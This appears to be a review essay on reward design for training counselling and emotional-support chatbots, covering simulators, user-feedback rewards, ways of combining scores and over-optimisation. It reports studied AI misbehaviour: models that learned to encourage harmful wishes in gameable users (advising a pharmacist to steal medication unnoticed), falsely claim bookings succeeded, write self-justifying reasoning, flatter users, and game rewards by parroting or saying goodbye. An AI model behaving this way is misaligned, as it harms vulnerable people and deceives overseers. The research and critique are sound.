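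| Model | Emotional support | Failures in support | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 79.9 | 4% | 80.9 |

The best version almost matched GPT-4o at emotional support, and its scores in mathematics, coding and following instructions changed by less than 2 points. But the scenarios imitate support from friends and family rather than professional counselling, and the training prompt described the conversation as a chat with a friend.

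### Is the reward verifiable?

Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores verifiable and argue that the scores avoid the reward hacking that affects learned reward models. The term "verifiable" comes from mathematics and coding, but a client's mood can't be checked against a known answer. A developer can read the reasoning behind each change in the score, which helps with auditing, but the score is still a language model's judgement. They also describe the score as deterministic, which would make it repeatable but not necessarily accurate.

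The test scenarios were new, but they covered the same eight hidden intentions as the training scenarios, and DeepSeek-V3 again played the client. A policy that had learned which replies DeepSeek-V3 rewards would do well in both sets of scenarios. The everyday chat test changed the subject but kept the simulation framework. The best model gained 24 points on it, compared with 66 in emotional support, and remained far behind GPT-4o. Some of what the model learned clearly carried over to other topics, but the test can't show whether people would notice an improvement.

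The best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 when it was tested with a more demanding client, who revealed less and responded well only to replies that addressed the hidden intention. The ordinary client might also respond to general encouragement. The main results don't include the untrained model's score with the demanding client, so it is unclear how much of the gain from training remained. A model trained with the demanding client did worse, scoring 44.7 with that same client, perhaps because a model that rarely pleases the client gets little reward to learn from.

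Wang and colleagues also observe that models trained without written reasoning tend to settle on safe, generic replies such as "You're not alone", yet these models scored 61.7 and 68.3. If this description is right, generic reassurance received a high reward. But an LLM judge rated the PPO version without reasoning highly for concrete suggestions (3.77 out of 5), which doesn't fit that description well.

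Wang and colleagues found that the policy had not simply learned to write longer replies. They also report that praise and "deep empathy" became more frequent but, as in EPITOME, their category of deep empathy includes invented stories from the supporter's own life.

The human evidence concerns the simulator. Zhang and colleagues gave four annotators 100 dialogue contexts and asked whether the client's mood should rise or fall. The simulator agreed with an annotator 85 per cent of the time on average, compared with 79 per cent agreement between annotators. The annotators also judged the simulator's written thoughts and predicted mood changes reasonable about 90 per cent of the time. This suggests the simulated reactions are plausible, but the annotators judged them before any policy had trained against the simulator.

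The emotion score also correlated at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship. This second piece of supporting evidence is weaker than it sounds, because DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire rather than a client. It rated how well the questionnaire's statements matched the inner thoughts that the simulator had written for the client.

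Simulated people may also be easier to influence than real ones. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that many language models were overly agreeable when they played the other person in a conversation, so the team fine-tuned its simulator on human dialogues. In a task where a model asks people to donate up to $2 to charity, the team's trained model raised an average of $0.85 from simulated donors, against $0.40 for a prompted GPT-3.5. With 15 real users, the averages were $0.57 and $0.51. Hong and colleagues attribute the larger gap in simulation to its higher share of unfriendly and sceptical donors, whom their model handled best. Whatever the reason, the trained model's advantage was much smaller with these users than in simulation.

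Even with a perfectly realistic client, the highest reward in *RLVER* would go to a policy that works out what each client wants and supplies it, whether or not it is good for them. In about a quarter of the training scenarios, the client wants to hear that they are not at fault or wants praise for what they did. In another quarter, the client wants critical analysis or help with self-reflection. Wang and colleagues argue that this variety limits reward hacking. It does penalise a policy that flatters everyone, but not one that flatters only the clients who want it.

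### Encouraging the clients who want encouragement

In an earlier experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated user approval in four settings, including one called therapy-talk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tens of thousands of profiles and opening messages for users struggling with problems such as gambling, drinking, theft or violence. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, wrote one reply to each message. Another copy of Llama rated the reply from 1 to 10 from the user's perspective.

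The training method was an iterated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual replies labelled good or bad. In each round, the top-rated sixteenth of conversations served as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, to imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down user feedback.

At first, Williams and colleagues made every user "gameable", meaning the user would reward a reply that supported a harmful wish. Within a few rounds, the model began to encourage such wishes. In one published example, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards is thinking of selling medication taken from work to buy more cards. The trained model calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices.

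In the next experiment, only some users were gameable. Their profiles implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave properly with almost everyone else.

For example, suppose a gameable user rates encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while any other user rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 7.

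| Policy | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone honest advice | 6.92 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 7.04 |

Targeting has the higher average, but by only 0.12 points. A developer who looked only at the average would see a slight improvement and have no reason to suspect that the model was harming one user in fifty.

The profiles made it almost obvious whom to target, so the team also tried weaker cues in a population where half the users were gameable. When the only cue was whether a user liked red or blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When the opening messages contained no cue, it used the conversation itself to tell users apart, and gave harmful replies to 75 per cent of gameable users and 20 per cent of the others.

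A service that remembers its users gives a policy many more cues. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that learn what each individual wants, but concedes that such a model could exploit users' emotional vulnerabilities or gradually shift their preferences to suit its own objectives.

Williams and colleagues' experiments involved no real users, and they acknowledge that several of their assumptions are unrealistic. They consider it especially unrealistic for every therapy-talk user to be gameable, since many people would probably value a difficult truth over validation. They also call it unrealistic that, in another setting, users who follow harmful advice have a good experience and then give higher ratings. The experiments therefore show that approval training can produce targeted harm, but they don't measure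 how often it does. They also don't show what happens over a course of counselling, because each therapy-talk conversation in the main experiments had only one reply.

Later work has partly addressed the lack of human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how models change the beliefs and behaviour of people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India in the areas of public policy, finance and health. However, it did not repeat the training experiment.

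### Filters and justifications

When a user approves of advice on stealing medication, the problem should be easy to spot, so Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried a general prompt, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in a fourth version used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

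In therapy-talk, the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than the model's average output, but the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour, apparently by generalising from borderline cases that the filter had accepted. In another setting, where a booking tool always failed, the unfiltered model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. A filtered counselling model might similarly stop praising a client's drinking and start steering the conversation away from it, though the team didn't test this.

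Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. Scores on existing tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often barely changed after training on approval. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

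The model's reasoning was not a reliable warning either. Williams and colleagues took a model trained on a user population that was 10 per cent gameable and asked it to reason privately before replying, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's profile. The team calls this motivated reasoning. The reward had never scored reasoning, so the distortion must have come indirectly, from training on replies. The observations are qualitative, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But a supervisor who read such reasoning would see concern for the client's welfare alongside a harmful reply.

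### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Meta has tested a related reward on real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a message a heart. They added its prediction to rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million user prompts.

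| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as a conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The policy learned to say goodbye, and the version with the highest weight sometimes did so at every turn. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one published comparison of replies to a user who says their day is going badly, the higher-scoring reply omits the closing question "What's on your mind?" and adds that tough times are temporary.

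Only about 1 in 1,000 messages gets a heart, so the 28 per cent rise amounts to roughly 3 more hearts per 10,000 messages, while replies containing "bye" increased by about 200 per 10,000. A reward based on a rare reaction can change how a model treats everyone, including the many people who never react.

The classifier predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been trained for hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts users gave. After the chatbot was trained for hearts, users gave more of them, but hearts became a less reliable sign of helpfulness. A more accurate classifier wouldn't have fixed that. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which are close to counselling. Han and colleagues don't report whether users in those conversations were better off.

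User approval also contributed to a failure at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

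The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The company notes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment, and the post doesn't compare the update with a version that lacked the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown. In its first statement, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

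The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of signal. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive user data, a decision it now calls wrong. Its release process had no test for sycophancy and did not yet include its research on emotional reliance.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and said its safety work would focus more on this use. None of these commitments removes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it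 risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

### When is a client's reaction still informative?

Clients often approve of replies that help them. A grieving client who wants someone to listen may be right about what they need, and a reply that makes them feel heard may be the best one available. But approval is a poor guide to benefit when what the client wants is part of the problem. If a client who drinks on weeknights is told they have earned a few glasses, they may feel understood and press thumbs-up that evening, before any consequences appear and without knowing what a different reply would have led to.

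Emotional reliance can grow in the same way. A client who feels calmer after each conversation has reason to rate it highly and come back, even if they are losing confidence in coping alone. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of a new user's messages that got a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. This is ambiguous evidence for a counselling model, because dependence also brings clients back.

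Complaints can be more useful than approval. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a client who answers a reflection with "no, that's not it" is correcting a mistake that an empathy classifier might have scored highly. But clients also dislike some good replies. Han and colleagues' classifier sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely give hearts to a refusal. So someone has to find out what the client objected to before training the model to avoid it.

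The question the client is asked matters too. The counselling dialogues that Hong and colleagues used include people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of their own negative emotion before and after the conversation. The change in rating measures relief better than a heart does, and it isn't a direct measure of whether they liked the supporter. It still misses effects that take weeks to appear. A developer could also ask whether the counsellor had understood the problem, or whether the client had felt pushed, since the client knows more about those things than any outside judge.

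## How are the parts combined into one number?

GRPO compares replies on a single number. A developer who has scored each reply for empathy, reasoning and predicted clinician preference therefore has to decide how much a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Developers use different rules to combine the scores, and these rules can rank the same replies differently.

Take an invented example. A client writes that they have stopped answering friends' messages, and that everybody would have an easier time without them. The policy samples three replies:

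- Reply A is stock sympathy plus a standard sentence about where to get help. It scores 0.95 for empathy, 0.6 for reasoning and 0.5 for preference.
- Reply B is one plain question, asking whether the client has been thinking about suicide. It scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7.
- Reply C is a warm, perceptive answer about friendship that misses the hint of suicide. It scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
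|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.683 | 0.667 | 0.867 | C, A, B |
| Harmonic mean | 0.636 | 0.663 | 0.864 | C, B, A |
| Product | 0.285 | 0.294 | 0.648 | C, B, A |
| Mean, minus 0.19 for a safety failure | 0.683 | 0.667 | 0.677 | A, C, B |
| Mean, with a safety gate | 0.683 | 0.667 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Harmonic mean, with a safety gate | 0.636 | 0.663 | 0 | B, A, C |

The harmonic mean of three scores is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a low score reduces the harmonic mean more than the ordinary mean. A safety gate sets the reward to zero when a separate check finds a safety failure.

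The mean ranks A above B because A's lead of 0.35 on empathy is larger than B's combined lead of 0.3 on the other two scores (0.1 and 0.2). If the developer lowers the weight on empathy from a third to just under 0.30 and splits the rest equally between the other two, B overtakes A. Clinical evidence will probably never be precise enough to choose between those two weights.

### Adding the scores up

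The simplest rule is a sum, and an early example comes from outside counselling. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers factual questions. One model predicts which reply people will prefer. Another estimates whether the chatbot has kept to each of 23 written rules, such as not making threats and not giving medical advice. The reward is

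R = P + (R_1 + … + R_n) / n − βT − γI

where P is the preference score and R_i is the score for following rule *i*. T is the length in tokens, and I is 1 if the reply has the wrong format. The constant β is small and γ is large. Because the two models' scores have different ranges, the team standardised them before adding them, by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation.

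When the team trained on preference alone, people liked the replies much better than those of a prompted model, but testers who tried to provoke violations also succeeded more often. Adding either the rule scores or hostile conversations to the training lowered the violation rate. Using both gave the lowest rate, and people still clearly preferred the replies to the prompted model's. Because people judged both the replies' appeal and the violations, this is good evidence that a second component can correct a fault in the first. The final system broke the targeted rule in only 8 per cent of hostile conversations, but it did no better than before on several rules, including the one against medical advice.

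In *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, Zhang and Ive set the weights for a counselling model by hand:

r = 1.1·quality + 1.2·emotion + 1.1·relevance + 0.7·empathy + 0.7·sentiment

The weights add up to 4.8 because large rewards were meant to offset a low learning rate. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was trained on scenes from the television series *In Treatment* to write a therapist's reply and then label the therapist's emotion with one of seven words.

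After reinforcement learning, the emotion label was right 99.34 per cent of the time. BLEU, which measures word overlap with the real reply on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.0108 after imitation alone to 0.0111, but fell from 0.0050 to 0.0042 on a second dataset. The emotion label had the highest weight of the five parts of the reward, so the 99.34 per cent shows that the policy learned what it was rewarded for and isn't a held-out measure of emotional skill. The size of the gain is also unclear, since the paper gives the accuracy after imitation as 92.29 per cent in a table and 95.37 per cent in the text.

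Most of the therapist labels in the data are "neutral", and Zhang and Ive acknowledge that the model overfits to that label. A client who can't stop thinking about their late grandmother gets the reply "And you wanna tell me what you wanna do for her?", labelled neutral.

A low BLEU score doesn't prove that replies are bad, because a good reply may share few words with the original. ROUGE-1, another overlap measure, rose by a fifth, but GPT-4o-mini's average rating rose only from 1.66 to 1.72 out of 5, and practical helpfulness hardly changed.

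The relevance term seems to have led the model to parrot clients. It measures how similar the reply is to the client's message, so repeating the message scores well. When a client says they don't know how to answer an ex's constant texts and asks for help, the model sometimes replies only, "So you're not sure how to respond?" Zhang and Ive suspect that they gave relevance too much weight. A lower weight would weaken the incentive to parrot but not remove it. They had hoped that five components would prevent reward hacking, but they report no comparison with equal weights or with fewer components.

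### A weight is only half of a component's influence

A component's effect on the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. Suppose an empathy score has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 across the replies in a group, while a preference score has a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Empathy then typically moves the total by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and preference moves it by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If the two scores are uncorrelated, empathy accounts for 91 per cent of the variance of the total, even though preference has the larger weight.

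*CorrGRPO* (2026) gives a similar example with three rewards, where the reward with the largest scale contributes about 91 per cent of the quantity GRPO uses to scale its advantages. A reward's spread also changes during training. For example, once every reply passes a format check, the check's scores no longer vary, so it has no influence, whatever its weight.

*GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward within the group before adding them, whereas GRPO adds them first. Suppose each group has two replies, scored on two pass-or-fail checks. In one group, the better reply passes one check and the worse reply passes neither, so the totals are 1 and 0. In another, the better reply passes both and the worse reply again passes neither, so the totals are 2 and 0. GRPO gives the better reply an advantage of +1 in both groups because it divides by the standard deviation of the totals. *GDPO* gives it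 +1 in the first group and +2 in the second, then rescales across the whole batch, which keeps the ratio.

Standardising the parts' scores brings each part's actual influence closer to its assigned weight. But like GRPO's own division by the standard deviation, it also enlarges small differences in score, which may be noise.

### Adjusting the weights during training

Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, used an algorithm to set the weights. They trained T5, a small language model, to write reflections in the style of motivational interviewing, with separate rewards for reflection quality, fluency and coherence with the client's message.

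Their method, DynaOpt, uses a bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which of several options pays best. At each round the bandit picks one reward and raises its weight, or leaves all the weights alone:

w_new = w_old · exp(γ / (K·p))

Here *p* is the probability that the bandit would pick that reward, γ controls the size of the step, and K is a constant. Dividing by *p* gives a larger boost to a reward that the bandit rarely picks. The policy trains for a while with the new weights and then answers a set of development prompts. The bandit's feedback is the total improvement in the three scores on those prompts, so choices that raise the total become more likely in later rounds.

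The team compared DynaOpt against equal weighting and against two methods that train on one reward at a time. The table gives changes relative to imitation alone, averaged over five runs. A higher edit rate means the reflection copies less of the client's wording.

| Method | Reflection | Fluency | Coherence | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in fixed rotation | −5.0% | +11.4% | +5.5% | −8.8% |
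| Bandit picks one reward at a time | −3.0% | +9.5% | +5.4% | −7.0% |
| Equal weights | +4.5% | +8.1% | +5.4% | −6.3% |
| DynaOpt | +7.8% | +7.0% | +5.0% | −4.9% |

DynaOpt improved reflection the most but slightly reduced fluency. Two experts in motivational interviewing rated a sample of replies from one run, and their ratings showed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, reflection was 32.1 with DynaOpt and 28.3 with equal weights, while fluency was 59.4 with DynaOpt and 60.3 with equal weights. These gaps are small, and Min and colleagues report no significance test. Even with DynaOpt, the typical reply fell between no reflection and a simple one.

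The edit rate, which was not part of the reward, fell with every method, so all the trained models copied more of the client's words than the model they started from. Changing the weights reduced this side effect but didn't remove it. The bandit can't detect this because it chooses weights using only the three scores that train the policy. If the reflection scorer had a quirk that was easy to exploit, raising its weight would produce higher scores, and the bandit would tend to raise it further.

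### Harmonic means and products

A harmonic mean rewards the policy most for improving its lowest score. For reply A in the invented example, a small improvement in preference (0.5) raises the harmonic mean about 3.6 times as much, (0.95 / 0.5)², as an equal improvement in empathy (0.95). The two improvements would raise an ordinary mean equally. But errors in the lowest score also have more effect on a harmonic mean, so a component that is low because its judge is strict or unreliable can dominate training.

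Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, use this rule for three scores from an LLM judge. Resonation is how well the model's written analysis understands the client, expression is how well the reply conveys that understanding, and reception is how the client would probably take it. A fourth score, from the viewpoint of a bystander, covers clarity, accuracy and the absence of flattery:

r = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception) − 0.5·(1 − bystander)

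Training with PERM raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.1 to 66.6 on EQ-Bench3, an emotional intelligence test that a language model grades out of 100. Training the same model with a general-purpose preference reward model raised its score to 62.3. In a blinded study, 68 participants judged the PERM-trained model's replies more empathic than the other trained model's 67 per cent of the time on EQ-Bench3 scenarios. On everyday messages like those in PERM's training data, the two models tied at 50 per cent.

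These results support the reward as a whole but give little evidence about the harmonic mean, because Wang and colleagues report no run that uses an ordinary average of the same scores. Their experiments instead remove components. Leaving out resonation lowered performance the most, from 66.6 to 62.3, while leaving out expression hardly changed it (66.2).

A product punishes low scores too, and developers sometimes use it for only some of the components. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, train a model that gives emotional support based on text and images. They average three scores for understanding the client and multiply the result by the other two:

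R = (visual + emotion + situation) / 3 × strategy × outcome

Ren and colleagues argue that accurate understanding can't make up for a poor choice of support or an unhelpful reply, so adding the scores would hide those failures. But multiplying all five scores would make the reward too sensitive to noise in any one of them. People preferred their system's replies to those of an earlier system, FIRES, in 75 per cent of comparisons. They had also changed the scores themselves and the way training assigns credit to parts of the output, so the formula may explain only part of that result.

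*EchoChat* (2026), which concerns spoken conversation, gives no reward for the model's later inferences and choice of strategy, however plausible they sound, if its perception of the client's emotion scores below a threshold.

Glaese and colleagues also used multiplication to choose among Sparrow's finished replies, multiplying the preference score by the geometric mean of the rule scores (the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores). If a reply is certain to follow 22 rules and has a 1 per cent chance of following the last, the ordinary mean of its rule scores is 0.96 and the geometric mean is 0.82. With 23 rules, even a near-certain violation lowers the reply's score by less than a fifth.

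### Penalties and gates

In the invented example, the mean, the harmonic mean and the product all rank C first, because none of the three components measures risk. The developer has to add a safety check and then decide how to include its result in the reward.

One way is to subtract a penalty, as Huang and colleagues do in TherapyGym. Under the plain mean, the penalty must exceed about 0.18 to put C below A, and 0.20 to put it below B as well. With a penalty of 0.19, C scores 0.677 against a group mean of 0.676, so it still has a tiny positive advantage. Training would then make C, which misses the hint, slightly more likely, and the reply that asks about suicide less likely. The penalty needed also depends on the other scores, so one that is large enough early in training may be too small once the policy writes more polished replies.

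A gate avoids this problem because high scores on the other parts cannot make up for a failure. *MOCC-R1* uses a gate for safety, while its discount for inconsistent reasoning can at most halve the reward. With a gate on the plain mean, the advantages in the example are +0.23 for A, +0.22 for B and −0.45 for C. The policy therefore learns to avoid C but learns little about how to choose between A and B.

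Gates and penalties also behave differently when every reply in a group fails. A gate sets all the rewards to zero, so the policy learns nothing from that message. If the replies all receive the same penalty instead, it cancels out, and training reinforces whichever unsafe reply scores best on empathy, reasoning and preference. The policy doesn't learn to respond to the hint in either case, because none of the sampled replies did.

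The safety check's mistakes matter more with a gate. A false alarm removes the whole reward from a good reply, and an unsafe reply that the check misses keeps its full reward. The TherapyGym judge raised more false alarms than correct ones, so it would be a poor basis for a gate.

*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) uses a separate reward for high-risk moments. A safe strategy earns a fixed positive amount, and any other strategy incurs a penalty. In theory, the chance of choosing a safe strategy approaches 1 as the penalty grows without limit. In practice, the reward can make unsafe replies less likely but doesn't block them, and the paper claims no strict guarantee because real penalties are finite and the policy sometimes tries strategies at random during training.

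### Priorities that change with each turn

All these formulas treat the first message and the tenth alike. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* objects that a client may need comfort first, then help in making sense of the problem, and only later a plan. Its method, CARE, uses a second language model that reads the conversation so far and writes a new rubric for each reply. The rubric gives weights to cognitive empathy (understanding), affective empathy (validation) and proactive empathy (helping the client act), and lists specific criteria under each. The reward is

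r = w_cog·s_cog + w_aff·s_aff + w_pro·s_pro

where the weights add up to 1 and each *s* is the average score on that dimension's criteria. Every reply in a GRPO group faces the same rubric.

In one published case, where a client is angry about a leaking pipe and a brother who won't help, the weights are 0.45 for proactive empathy, 0.30 for cognitive empathy and 0.25 for affective empathy. For a parent who blames themselves for a son's withdrawal, the weight for affective empathy is 0.45 instead of 0.25.

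The team tested the parts of the method on SentientBench, where a language model plays a client whose mood supplies the score, out of 100:

| Reward | Score | Conversations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full CARE rubric | 91.4 | 2% |
| New criteria each turn, equal weights | 64.2 | 24% |
| New weights each turn, fixed criteria | 41.6 | 41% |
| Reward model that gives a single score | 22.9 | 65% |

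New criteria therefore seem to matter more than new weights. Changing the weights alone didn't beat a simpler reward. RLVER, which directly rewards the simulated client's final mood, scored 46.5 in the same tests, slightly more than the version with fixed criteria.

Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology also compared single replies without knowing which model had written them. Excluding ties, they chose CARE's reply 51.5 per cent of the time, RLVER's 24.6 per cent and the one from MICA, another emotional support system, 23.9 per cent. This comparison is more convincing than the simulated scores, though none of the annotators was a client in need of help.

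The rubrics often disagree with human preferences. On 166 held-out pairs of replies, they scored the reply people had preferred higher in 59.4 per cent of cases and the other reply higher in 29.1 per cent, with ties in the rest. On EQ-Bench3, one of the three language models used as graders also rated CARE's replies less warm than the untrained model's (7.8 against 9.7 out of 20), while the other two showed little change. PERM, tested in the same way, beat the untrained model on EQ-Bench3 with all three graders. On SentientBench's longer conversations, it scored about the same as the untrained model with two graders and worse with the third. PERM trains on single replies with a fixed rubric.

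### When components share a bias or a gap

If two components rise and fall together, adding them counts the common part twice. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, give the exact relation. For standardised scores, the covariance between the total and component *k* is

w_k + Σ w_j·ρ_jk

where the sum covers every other component *j*, and ρ_jk is its correlation with *k*. Suppose empathy has a weight of 0.2, preference has 0.8 and they correlate at 0.5. Empathy's covariance with the total is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, three times its nominal weight.

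The part that the component scores share may be a bias. Suppose an empathy classifier, a reasoning judge and a preference model all give longer replies higher scores, so that length explains a quarter of the variance of each score, and the scores have nothing else in common. In an equally weighted sum of the three standardised scores, length explains half of the variance, because the effects of length add up while the unrelated parts partly cancel. With six such components, it would explain two thirds. Adding components can therefore strengthen a policy's incentive to write longer replies. Sparrow's small penalty for every token works against this, but the penalty is there only because its developers had thought of length.

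Olaleye and colleagues instead transform the scores so that they no longer correlate, then add them. They tested this on models that learn to call software tools. With three rewards, the training reward was 3.8 per cent higher than with *GDPO*, but accuracy on held-out tasks was no better. The two methods also standardised the scores differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the correlation.

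The method can turn a reward into a penalty. With two rewards weighted *a* and *b*, this happens to the one with the smaller weight once their correlation exceeds 2ab / (a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics run with those weights and nearly identical rewards, the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. A counselling developer who weighted preference at 1 and empathy at 0.3 could penalise empathy in the same way. Some of the correlation may also be worth keeping, since a reply that understands the client should score well on both preference and empathy.

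A flaw that every component misses is harder to fix than a bias they all share. If two replies get the same score on every component, any formula that uses only those scores gives them the same total. For example, if no component detects when a reply encourages avoidance, no formula can penalise the reply for it.

Components built on similar language models may well miss the same faults. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had models from four companies advise simulated caregivers who had just learned of a relative's dementia. All four wrote too much and offered solutions before exploring the situation. The study tested the models as advisers, not as reward components. But if models also favour early advice when they score replies, an empathy judge, a reasoning judge and a preference model trained on GPT-4o's labels could all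 reward it.

PERM offers more direct evidence. GPT-4o-mini gave all its scores, and when the bystander penalty was weak or absent, the policy started writing fawning replies. The harmonic mean didn't prevent this, presumably because they scored well enough on all three empathy measures. Without the bystander score, warmth on EQ-Bench3 was higher (13.1 against 12.7 out of 20), but a score for balancing empathy with practical help was lower (12.5 against 13.4). The bystander rubric helped because it lists flattery as a fault. Its exact weight mattered much less. Weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 gave overall scores of 66.2, 66.6 and 66.4.

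## What does long training on clinicians' preferences do to the replies?

The harm done by a flawed reward can depend on how long training lasts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy reward models to predict its choices. When they trained a policy on one of these proxies, both scores rose at first, but the gold score later peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising, which they call over-optimisation.

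In their reinforcement learning runs, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score starts at 0 and peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). By 2.7 times that distance, the whole gain has gone.

Gao and colleagues think the fall in the gold score comes mainly from the policy reaching kinds of reply that the reward model's training data didn't cover. More training pairs reduced the problem. Simple random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall, because the gold score would still rise with them, only more slowly than the proxy score.

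Because the gold standard was itself a reward model, the experiment shows two models diverging, which is not quite the same as a model diverging from what people want. The score also need not rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the curve's shape depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that training favours. But the same pattern can occur without a preference reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on rubrics reached its best held-out medical score, 31.2 per cent, at around step 240. The held-out score then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent.

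### Two hundred steps at Sword Health

In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues reported the same curve in counselling. Their policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model already fine-tuned once for clinical appropriateness. At each step it replied to 32 messages from a private, anonymised set of 10,000 real conversation samples. At that rate, 200 steps use only 6,400 messages, so the policy had little chance to memorise them.

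The company's reward model was trained on about 30,000 examples derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. It matched the recorded preference in 78.5 per cent of test pairs.

Baldo and colleagues used the benchmark from *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) as a held-out measure. One language model plays a patient from a detailed profile, the model under test plays the counsellor, and an LLM judge scores the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five axes. The team tested each saved version of the policy with 50 simulated patients, using GLM 5.2 as both patient and judge.

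The reward rose throughout training. The MindEval score peaked at 3.69, and at step 200 it was 3.37. The table compares the best version with the average of those saved in the last 50 steps:

| MindEval axis | Best version | Last 50 steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | −0.12 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | −0.15 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | −0.23 |
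| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | 3.76 | 3.51 | −0.25 |
| AI-specific communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | −0.77 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | −0.30 |

The axis that fell most covers whether the counsellor sounds natural, avoids stock phrases and keeps track of the conversation. Its drop accounts for half of the overall decline. The other four axes fell by an average of 0.19.

### The habits the policy learned

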